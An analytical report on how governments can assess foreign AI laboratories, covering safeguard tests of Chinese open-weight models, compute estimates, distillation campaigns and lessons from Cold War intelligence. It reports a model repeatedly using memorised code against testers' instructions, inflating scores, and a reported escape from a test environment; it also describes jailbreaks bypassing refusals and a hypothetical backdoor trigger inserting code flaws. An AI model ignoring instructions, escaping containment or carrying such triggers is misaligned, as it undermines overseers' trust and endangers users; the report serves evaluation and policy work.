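CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show why a single score for safeguards would be misleading. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used well-known tricks to get round its refusals. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that required building a working exploit, perhaps because nobody had stated a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

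These comparisons slightly favour the American models. Companies that control access to their models can add separate programs that screen requests and answers, and CAISI left those programs on when it tested the American safeguards. GLM-5.2's only safeguard was its training, as it would be if somebody downloaded the model. This comparison is right for judging how easily a criminal could misuse each model, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than American developers do.

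Anthropic found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed on Anthropic's own protected models (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). An independent test would be more convincing, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was comparing GLM-5.3 with its own products. The conclusion is still plausible, since UK AISI met no refusals from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

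The House chairmen estimate that stripping an open-weight model of its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing, so the exact refusal rate hardly matters to a determined attacker. Public tests have settled the question of safeguards about as well as secret tests could. Governments should assume that hostile users can access any ability a released model has.

Irregular's work on GLM-5.3 showed that a model's memory of existing code can inflate measurements of its ability to find unknown flaws. In a separate set of tests, the company planted flaws in open-source software and asked the model to find them. Reviewers found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs. The model could compare the altered software with the original it remembered and notice what had changed, but an attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean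 original to use for comparison.

Cutting off internet access would not have stopped the model from reproducing the code, because it had learned the code in training. Irregular had seen American models reproduce remembered code too. In some runs the testers told GLM-5.3 not to do this, but it repeatedly did. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would have recorded those runs as successes, without showing that the model had used memorised code despite being told not to.

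### Behaviour that ordinary tests can miss

The House report warns that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A model's behaviour can depend heavily on how somebody asks a question. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the problem.

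A developer could hide a trigger much narrower than the language of the prompt, which is an obvious thing for testers to vary. For example, a model could write secure code except when a user mentions the name of a certain American power company's internal software, and then add a small flaw that an attacker could use later. Testers would have to guess the name. Even a trigger of five ordinary words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take about 3 × 10²³ forms, far too many to try one by one.

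With the weights, researchers can look inside the model for unusual patterns as well as asking it questions. They can also check the code it writes for flaws, whatever the cause. But a clean result would mean only that they had not found a trigger. This is one case where secret intelligence might improve testing of a released model. If a source reported which company a Chinese agency wanted to attack, testers could try prompts about that company first. They would need security clearances to learn which prompts to try, even though anyone can download the model.

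*Red Lines* also proposes a classified programme at the Energy Department for attacking Chinese models to find their weaknesses. So Remler, who wants CAISI to publish its findings, does not think public testing is enough. His two proposals are fairly compatible, since CAISI could publish general scores quickly while cleared testers looked for problems that depended on secret information about weapons or Chinese intelligence operations.

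### A released model as a minimum

A released model shows only the minimum its maker can do, because the maker may also have a stronger model or a version of the released model from before safeguards were added. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only Z.ai could study and alter the weights.

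Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case. Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights, and said so at launch (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot therefore had, at least for a while, a version that was better at writing exploits than the published one. The published version did about as well as Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks, but those tests measure more than exploit writing, so they don't show how much of that ability Moonshot removed.

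Moonshot deserves some credit for this, because an open-weight developer cannot add the protection after release. But the change also makes outside testing less informative. As a company gets better at removing dangerous abilities before release, tests of its public model reveal less about what the company, or a government that can compel its help, could do with the original.

CAISI's scale allows a rough estimate of how much a delayed release might hide. If a Chinese developer kept a new model private for three months and improved at the American pace of about 58 points a month, its private model would be about 174 points ahead of its public one. On a task that the public model solves 24% of the time, the private one would succeed about 46% of the time. The developer might be improving more slowly, or might have no better model than its public one, but evaluators could not find out by testing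 the public model, however many tests they ran.

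## What an assessment of a closed foreign programme must find out

To assess what a foreign laboratory has kept to itself, analysts have to split the problem into smaller questions that some evidence might answer. There are at least eight:

1. Which models has the laboratory built but not released?
2. How much computing power can it use, including smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad?
3. How does it train its models, and on what data?
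4. How far does AI speed up its research?
5. Who works there?
6. How well does it secure and control its models?
7. Which military or intelligence bodies use them?
8. What do the country's leaders intend?

The best public guide to the evidence is research on verifying AI treaties, which covers how one country could catch another secretly training a forbidden model. An intelligence agency faces much the same problem without the treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five methods that need no permission from the other country: satellite and aerial images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds intercepted communications and public research papers.

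These methods would work somewhat better under a treaty. Scher points out that arms control agreements from SALT I to New START barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. China has made no such promise about AI, so it is free to hide what it can.

### Unreleased models

A laboratory often gives a public sign that it has a stronger model than those it has released. Its researchers may publish results from a model that nobody can download, or its executives may promise a release date. These signs are better evidence that the model exists than of how good it is. Intercepted messages or a source on the staff could supply test scores and the date employees began using the model.

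The closest public example of such an inquiry is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had Anthropic's consent. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees as one of the most useful dates in the assessment. That date puts a model the company never released on the same timeline as its public ones. With dates and scores for a Chinese laboratory, an analyst could add its unreleased models to CAISI's chart of ability against release date and see whether the gap between private and public models was growing.

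Model names and reported scores can mislead. Developers keep many versions of a model, so three names in intercepted messages might refer to three new models or to one model at three stages of training. A source might also be repeating what a manager said to impress the staff. A model evaluator could check whether the reported scores are consistent with each other. For example, a large gain in mathematics with none on long software tasks may mean that the laboratory trained the model narrowly on mathematics, and analysts should be slow to call it a new generation.

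### Computing power

Frontier training takes thousands of chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. Outsiders can therefore investigate computing power more easily than anything else on the list. The public evidence includes company accounts, commercial satellite images and private lists of Chinese data centres. An intelligence agency can add sharper images, intercepted orders and stolen records. Wasil and colleagues pair each of their five methods with ways to evade it:

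| Method | What it could reveal | How a country could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Large sites, cooling units, deliveries of equipment, heat | Build underground; release the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site can do | Mask the site's energy use; put it inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Sudden imports of advanced chips | Make chips at home; use older chips |
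| Financial records | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and what they are for | Impose strict secrecy; keep the organisation small |

Satellites are good at finding large buildings. Commercial ones can show details less than a metre across, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check governments' reports on their nuclear activities. But a warm building the size of a data centre may be used only to stream video, and a confirmed AI site may be half empty.

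A site's electricity supply limits the number of chips it can run. Wasil and colleagues mention grid data obtained by espionage as one source, but warn that such coarse measurements might detect only large projects. It is also hard to tell what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that power consumption would probably be a poor guide to what a chip is doing if a government were trying to disguise it.

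Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas many small sites can increasingly train one model together over a network. They give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site that could take part in a large training run. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it would need about 7 megawatts. Fourteen such sites would hold about as many chips as one 100-megawatt site, but analysts who looked only for very large buildings would miss them all.

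Counting chips has its own gaps. Official trade figures leave out smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad never enter the country. If Moonshot used advanced chips in Thailand, as the president's science adviser has said, someone who counted every chip in China would still have underestimated Moonshot's computing power. Bank records or a rental company's customer list might reveal the rental, unless the customer was a shell company.

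Specialists in chips and power grids can probably do most of this work without a model evaluator. But someone who understands training would ask how fast the connections between the chips are, because slow connections may be enough for answering users' questions but make a site nearly useless for training with other sites.

### A worked estimate for one site

Suppose that an agency finds a site in China with a 100-megawatt power supply and thinks a laboratory used it for 90 days to train a model. Assume that each chip, together with its share of the cooling and other equipment, needs 1.4 kilowatts:

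100,000 kilowatts / 1.4 kilowatts per chip ≈ 71,000 chips

Assume also that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that it achieves 40% of this speed in practice because it spends part of the time waiting for data or for other chips. This percentage is the utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The most powerful AI systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Wasil and colleagues, so this run would be about 22 times as large. But the agency's chip count may be wrong. Half of the building might be empty, or the laboratory might have an equal number of chips at a second site. Utilisation might be as low as 20% if the equipment keeps breaking down, or as high as 50% if the engineers are very good.

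| Number of chips | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 71,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 143,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁶ |

The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, although the agency knows where the site is, how much power it has and how long the training took. Secret evidence could narrow the range considerably. An invoice might establish the number of chips, and engineers' complaints about breakdowns might help the agency estimate their utilisation.

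Even an exact count of operations would not determine the model's ability. The laboratory might have spent 60% of the total on experiments and failed attempts, which would leave about 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations for the final model. If its methods could be anywhere from a third to three times as efficient as American ones, estimates of the equivalent number of operations using American methods would span a ninefold range, even with an exact count. With the tenfold range in the table as well, the highest estimate would be 90 times the lowest.

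The total also leaves out what happens after the main training run. Distillation can improve a model with little compute, and users can get better results by letting it work on a problem for longer. Two laboratories that had each used 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations could therefore have very different models.

### Training methods and data

New methods are much harder to detect than data centres. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. At 1.4 kilowatts each, eight chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips this small.

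A laboratory can't do all its research on that scale. Many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only in large models. Researchers who want to advance the frontier therefore eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to notice, though by then they may have had the idea for a year.

Research papers are the main public source on methods, and laboratories decide what to put in them. An intercepted discussion or a stolen piece of code could reveal a technique that the papers omit. It could also lead analysts to pursue an idea that the laboratory tried once and dropped. A model evaluator, particularly one who has also trained models, might be able to tell whether a technique was new, and could repeat the laboratory's experiment on a small scale to see whether the technique helped.

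American companies have some of the best evidence about Chinese training data, in their records of attempts to distil their models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy legitimate customer could easily match the average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts. It compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and sometimes checked with other companies that had seen the same users, according to TechInformed. It said it had traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

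OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and Microsoft's security researchers saw signs of it as early as 2024, according to Just Security. An intelligence agency would have to work hard to learn the names of a laboratory's researchers, the skills they were trying to teach a model and when they collected the data. Anthropic got at least some of this information from its own customer records.

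The US government made much broader accusations that September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained through distillation. An analyst who took the figure at face value would have overestimated how efficient DeepSeek's own methods were.

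The advisory contains at least one apparent mistake, though. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the two American models didn't come out until that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or merged two lists. The mistake doesn't undermine the whole advisory, but someone who followed model releases closely would probably have caught it.

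Company records have other limits. Chinese developers reach American models through resellers, so a company could easily blame a laboratory for somebody else's traffic. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The records show which answers a laboratory collected, but not whether it trained a model on them. American AI companies also have a commercial interest in portraying Chinese competitors as copyists.

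Evaluators could help with the second of these problems when the Chinese model is public. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. If an unusual error from those answers later appeared in a Chinese model, that would be fairly good evidence that the laboratory had trained on them. Neither the company nor the evaluator could make this check on a secret military model. A military laboratory that used only its own data might never appear in an American company's records.

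### How far AI speeds up the research

A laboratory that uses AI to do its research could catch up faster than its past progress suggests. American companies may also have some evidence of such use. MiniMax, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Code for its own software work, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. But records of how much a customer uses a tool are little help in estimating how much faster the customer's models improve as a result.

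METR tried to answer that question for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with access that no foreign intelligence agency could expect. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

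Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and called that guess substantially uncertain.

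Other measures of the speed-up gave quite different numbers. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. In July, METR (2026) had worked from Anthropic's published figure that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. On one standard economic model, if half of a researcher's work used to be coding, eight times as much code of the same quality makes the researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). Neither number measures how fast the models improve, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for chips, and many experiments will fail.

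An intelligence agency could easily confuse these numbers. Suppose it intercepted an internal survey in which a Chinese laboratory's engineers said that AI made them 12 times faster. Even if the survey were authentic and the engineers honest, it would be poor evidence that the laboratory was about to overtake its American competitors. METR (2026) made a similar criticism of Anthropic in May, saying that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because of how the company had framed the questions. Model evaluators are probably more useful here than on any other question, because they know which of these numbers to ignore.

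The assessment also shows how much an outsider can miss even when a company cooperates and publishes a good deal. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version of the same report, and thought this more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. A foreign analyst who read only the public version would not have known how close to two the company thought it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

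Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The public could read METR's conclusion but had to trust METR about the redacted evidence. The one-line summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave the figure of two without its range, and a president who reads only the first line of an intelligence report could miss the range in the same way.

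Seeing the secret evidence did not settle the matter either. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. One good source inside a Chinese laboratory might not provide the answer, because the source's colleagues may not know how much AI is helping them.

Uncertainty of this size would greatly affect an estimate of when a rival will catch up. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale. If American models keep gaining 58 points a month, a Chinese laboratory that far behind would catch up in about 26 months if it improved 1.3 times as fast, in eight months at twice the American pace, and in four months at three times. The American pace would not stay constant in practice, but the example shows how much even METR's range would change a forecast.

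### People, security and military users

Public sources on a laboratory's staff include the author lists of its papers, job advertisements and conference programmes. The number of people to follow is fairly small, as Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the researchers worldwide who are relevant to frontier AI. If several specialists in the same subject stop publishing at once, they may have joined a secret project or a start-up that doesn't publish. Payroll records or intercepted messages could show which.

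An employee willing to talk could answer several of the questions at once. Scher suggests offering rewards, and asylum that includes the employee's family. He points to the US financial regulator's scheme, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money the regulator collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But rewards also attract people who exaggerate, and a government can send a false defector. A model evaluator could test the source with detailed questions about the training run, which someone who had not worked on it would find hard to answer. Polygraph tests are not a reliable check. The CIA and the NSA require them for all their staff, but scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool.

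Counting staff will also become less informative as AI takes over more of the research. A secret project that once needed 300 people might need 30, with copies of a model doing the rest. Scher expects the copies to be much harder to detect than human researchers.

How well the laboratory secures its models matters because a thief or another government could steal a badly guarded one. A model that its developers cannot control might also cause unintended harm. Outsiders can learn a little from safety documents and from accidents, such as Kimi K3's reported escape from a test environment. An agency that breaks into the laboratory's network learns more, though the files it finds there could be decoys. The evaluator judges whether the precautions would work, including whether the model's weights could leave the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing this with strong security and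 then watching the data centre closely. Without such measures, even the laboratory's own managers may not know how many copies exist.

The Chinese army's published requests for proposals make military use look easier to establish than it is. A contract between an AI company and a military unit might be for hacking or for translating manuals, and the two may have similar prices. Intercepted messages could reveal the purpose, but they could also describe a demonstration rehearsed for a visiting general, which would make the system look much more reliable than it was.

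Without relying on spying, evaluators can take a Chinese open-weight model, retrain it for hacking in a secure laboratory and measure how much it improves. The result would be a plausible minimum for what a competent military team could achieve with the same model and similar data. If secret evidence then showed that the real team had better data or more chips, the evaluators could repeat the experiment with those.

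### What leaders intend

Leaders' speeches, plans and budgets are public, but governments write them partly for foreign readers. An intercepted conversation or a source in a ministry might come closer to what leaders think, but it might also reveal only one official's case for a policy that the others later rejected. Junior officials may not know the plan, if senior officials have even decided on one. Leaders could also change their minds after a single demonstration.

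People with special knowledge of politics in Beijing should keep the lead, because a model evaluator doesn't have it. But the evaluator can check whether a stated aim is technically feasible with the resources leaders have given it. If an official says China will build a superhuman system within a year, but the responsible laboratory has only 5,000 old chips, the official is probably bluffing or badly informed. A laboratory with 200,000 chips and a modest public goal is more worrying, because it could change its goal much faster than a rival government could detect the change.

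Evidence about one question can also mislead analysts about another. Analysts who believe that a country's leaders want to dominate AI may see every new data centre as part of that plan, even one built by a retailer. It would be better to estimate the computing power first and have someone who has not seen the political reporting check the result.

### Holding the model, querying it, or working from indirect evidence

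The strength of any conclusion depends mostly on how much access evaluators have to the model. If they have the weights, they can draw strong conclusions about what the model can do. They can run the same task 1,000 times, and if the model fails every time, its true success rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. Conclusions about what the model cannot do are somewhat weaker, because the owner may know a better way to use it, and every test could miss a hidden trigger. If the copy is stolen, the evaluators also need to know how old it is, because even a perfect test of last year's model would be weak evidence about this year's.

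If evaluators can only send questions to the model, a success is strong evidence that the system behind the interface can do the task, provided no person is helping it, but a failure is only weak evidence that it can't. After ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and the owner may have limited the attempts, filtered the answers or substituted a weaker model. Scher and Thiergart say that one of the main difficulties in checking another country's AI is ensuring that testers have the correct model. Secure hardware could help prove that the model under test is the one in use, but the owner would have to agree to it, and existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. Evaluators who can only query the model can therefore set a fairly confident minimum for what the service could do on the day of the test, but only a tentative maximum.

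With indirect evidence alone, analysts can be confident about some of the inputs. In the example of the 100-megawatt site, they could safely say that the laboratory did not perform 10²⁸ operations there in 90 days, since that is 45 times the central estimate. They can be less confident about what the model can do. METR had internal records and willing witnesses and still could not rule out either 1.3 or three for the rate of improvement, so an agency assessing an unwilling laboratory should usually expect a wider range. If the agency has nothing better than estimates of chips and methods, it can offer a range of possible abilities with low confidence, and perhaps say which end is more likely.

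The laboratory's own test results would be the best indirect evidence. If an agency obtained these from two independent sources, and evaluators knew the tasks, the number of attempts and how much help the model had received, the evaluators might state the model's minimum ability with moderate confidence.

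## Whether secrecy makes assessments better or worse

An agency that obtained a foreign laboratory's test results could still misjudge them, because secret evidence is often incomplete and few people can check it. Weapons intelligence has some well-documented examples of what secrets added and how analysts misread them. The four cases chosen here are useful for finding out where the mistakes came from, but they cannot give a general rate of failure, because inquiries tend to study disasters and routine successes often stay classified.

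### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast how many it would deploy, publishing their joint judgements within government as National Intelligence Estimates. The February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964*, forecast 140–200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, gives the true number of launchers as four.

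| Date | Estimate of February 1960 | Air Force view, February 1960 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | No figure | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The agencies could track Soviet test flights, and U-2 spy planes had photographed part of the country. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had also boasted that mass production of missiles had begun, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in 1959. But nobody had found a working missile base. By April 1960 a group from several agencies had examined about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only the test range.

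Analysts filled this gap in collection by assuming that the Soviets would deploy their first missile widely, since they kept testing it. But the missile was cumbersome and could not hold its fuel for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few launchers while they waited for a better one. Institutional interests probably made the error worse. The Air Force, which had its own missiles and bombers to pay for, gave the highest long-term forecasts. It also did not share its list of suspected sites until the agencies' joint missile committee asked for it in writing.

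Better secret intelligence then corrected the estimate. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, told his British and American handlers in 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. The U.S. intelligence community's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the estimate of current Soviet launchers to 10–25, and its forecast for mid-1963 proved right. The public record would have been a poor substitute, since Khrushchev was boasting about missiles he did not have.

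Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, reported in February 1960 that doubling or tripling the number of analysts would probably not speed up progress. Technical advice from American missile contractors was more useful. They explained what a large deployment involved, and Inlow calculated that the Soviets would need up to 500,000 construction workers. It was hard to see how spies and spy planes could have missed them all. American AI developers could give analysts the same kind of help with a suspected Chinese training run, but they could not make up for the lack of a source.

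### Team B

In the following decade the agencies instead underestimated the Soviet missile build-up. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that they had predicted the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that they would not greatly exceed it. The Soviets did both. In 1976 President Ford's intelligence advisory board persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to let outsiders reassess the secret evidence. The outsiders, known as Team B, formed two panels on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives.

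*Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the report of Team B's third panel, states that the panel's organisers deliberately picked people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. After twelve weeks, the panel concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the agencies of relying too heavily on data from satellites and other technical sources, and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

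Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to check the American estimates. The agencies had a good count of the missiles but overestimated their accuracy, which is usually measured as the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. For the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads, they estimated about 470 metres before Team B and generally assumed about 400 metres afterwards. The true figure was 650–700 metres, so the revision after Team B's challenge made the estimate worse. For the improved missiles of the late 1970s, they estimated 220–280 metres, when the true figure was about 350–430 metres.

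Such errors matter a great deal when the target is a missile silo. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 250 metres. If half the warheads land within 250 metres of their targets, one warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the silo and two have a 75% chance. If half land within 400 metres instead, the chances fall to about 24% and 42%. According to Podvig, the agencies credited the Soviet force with an ability to destroy American silos that it barely reached ten years later, in 1991.

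Soviet intentions are harder to check. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former officials described leaders who saw that nuclear war would be a catastrophe but still supported preparations to fight one. Team B therefore seems to have been right about the preparations but wrong about how confident Soviet leaders were. Its criticism of the agencies' methods has held up better. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the habits Team B criticised still distort American assessments.

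The main fault was in the analysis, but politics affected who was chosen to do it. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) was milder. The committee approved of outside review and found the technical panels constructive, but thought the choice of members for the panel on objectives had predetermined its conclusions.

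### Soviet biological weapons and Iraq

In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made medicines. American officials suspected cheating, particularly after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviets had an offensive programme. He was right, but his agencies knew little about the programme's size or Biopreparat's role.

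Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, changed that when he defected to Britain in 1989. He described a large network of laboratories and work on plague that antibiotics could not treat. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, confirmed much of his account after leaving for the United States in 1992, the year the Russian government admitted that the programme had continued. The earlier mistakes came mostly from the limits of intelligence collection, because a satellite could photograph a Biopreparat building but could not show whether the people inside were making vaccines or weapons.

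The agencies also made the opposite mistake about Soviet weapons. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviets and their allies of spreading toxins in Southeast Asia, partly on the evidence of yellow spots on leaves. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other outside scientists found that the spots were bee droppings. But Meselson thought for years that the Soviet explanation for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, contaminated meat, was plausible. He changed his mind after his team investigated there in the 1990s and traced the outbreak to a military laboratory.

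After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than American intelligence agencies had thought. In October 2002 the agencies made the opposite error, judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied heavily on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological laboratories, and on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

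A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed both collection and analysis. The source known as Curveball had made up his story, and the German intelligence service handling him gave the Americans very little direct access to him. The commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, though it thought the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. It had no mandate to examine how the Bush administration used the intelligence.

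The case of Iraq's aluminium tubes suggests that having cleared experts is not enough to prevent bad assessments. The Energy Department's specialists had clearances, saw the evidence and correctly judged that the tubes were probably for rockets, but the other agencies mostly overruled them. A model evaluator who doubted an alarming report about a Chinese laboratory could also be overruled, unless the people writing the assessment had to answer the objection.

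### What carries over to AI

The missile gap ended when satellites found the bases, which took about two years to build and then stayed where they were. Nothing so visible shows what a model can do. Computing power is comparable to the number of Soviet missiles, but ability is more like their accuracy, which the agencies misjudged even when their count was right. A laboratory might also train a new model in three months, so an estimate that took six months to agree on could describe an older model.

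Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is probably the closest comparison to a secret AI project, because it used ordinary scientific equipment in buildings with a civilian purpose. One well-placed defector revealed more about it than years of photographs. But relying on a single defector is risky. Curveball, an Iraqi defector, fabricated claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories that the United States used to justify invading Iraq in 2003.

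Analysts have much better public evidence about AI than their predecessors had about Soviet plague research. Chinese companies publish papers and release models, and the public signs that preceded DeepSeek's R1 suggest that secret evidence should supplement the public evidence. Even with both, analysts may overlook how their own country affects what they are studying. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA retrospective on estimates of the Soviet Union, says analysts almost never considered that American policies, and even their own estimates, might affect Soviet military programmes. A report on China's AI plans should include how Beijing might respond to American plans.

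### Secret test questions

Secrecy in testing has drawbacks, but it keeps dangerous material out of print and makes it harder for models to memorise the answers, which can inflate a score considerably. If a model can really solve 40% of a test but has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions, it will score about 58%.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding and correcting errors in a test. MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was for years one of the most widely used measures of AI models. In 2024, researchers led by Aryo Gema of the University of Edinburgh rechecked a sample of the questions. They estimated that about 6.5% of all the test's questions contained errors, including wrong answers in the key and wording too unclear to answer. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. Correcting the errors changed the ranking of models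 in some subjects.

A model that understood virology perfectly could have done badly on MMLU's faulty virology questions, and an evaluator might have concluded that it was harmless. If a classified test of dangerous biology had similar faults, the few people with access might never notice. Publication did not bring a quick correction either, since MMLU had been public for nearly four years before its faults were corrected.

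The same problem affects elicitation and comparisons between models. Outsiders could notice the unexplained difference between two scores for GLM-5.2 because CAISI had published both, and they could challenge the framing of its DeepSeek report because they had the figures. They can't make either check on the NSA's classified hacking benchmark. Evaluators could limit the damage by publishing their methods and a few harmless sample questions, letting cleared specialists from outside the agency audit the rest, and releasing old questions once they have replaced them. They would still have to keep the most dangerous questions secret permanently.

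### Intelligence Community Directive 203

American intelligence agencies already have rules meant to prevent some of the failures over Iraq. Congress called for tests of analytic quality in 2004, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued Directive 203 in 2007. It revised the directive in 2015 and approved it again in 2023.

ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. Analysts must also follow nine rules of method, which include describing the quality of their sources, separating evidence from assumptions, considering other explanations and telling readers when a judgement has changed. Agencies review samples of their work against these standards, and an ombudsman hears complaints about bias or political pressure.

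Analysts who state a likelihood have to use a fixed scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

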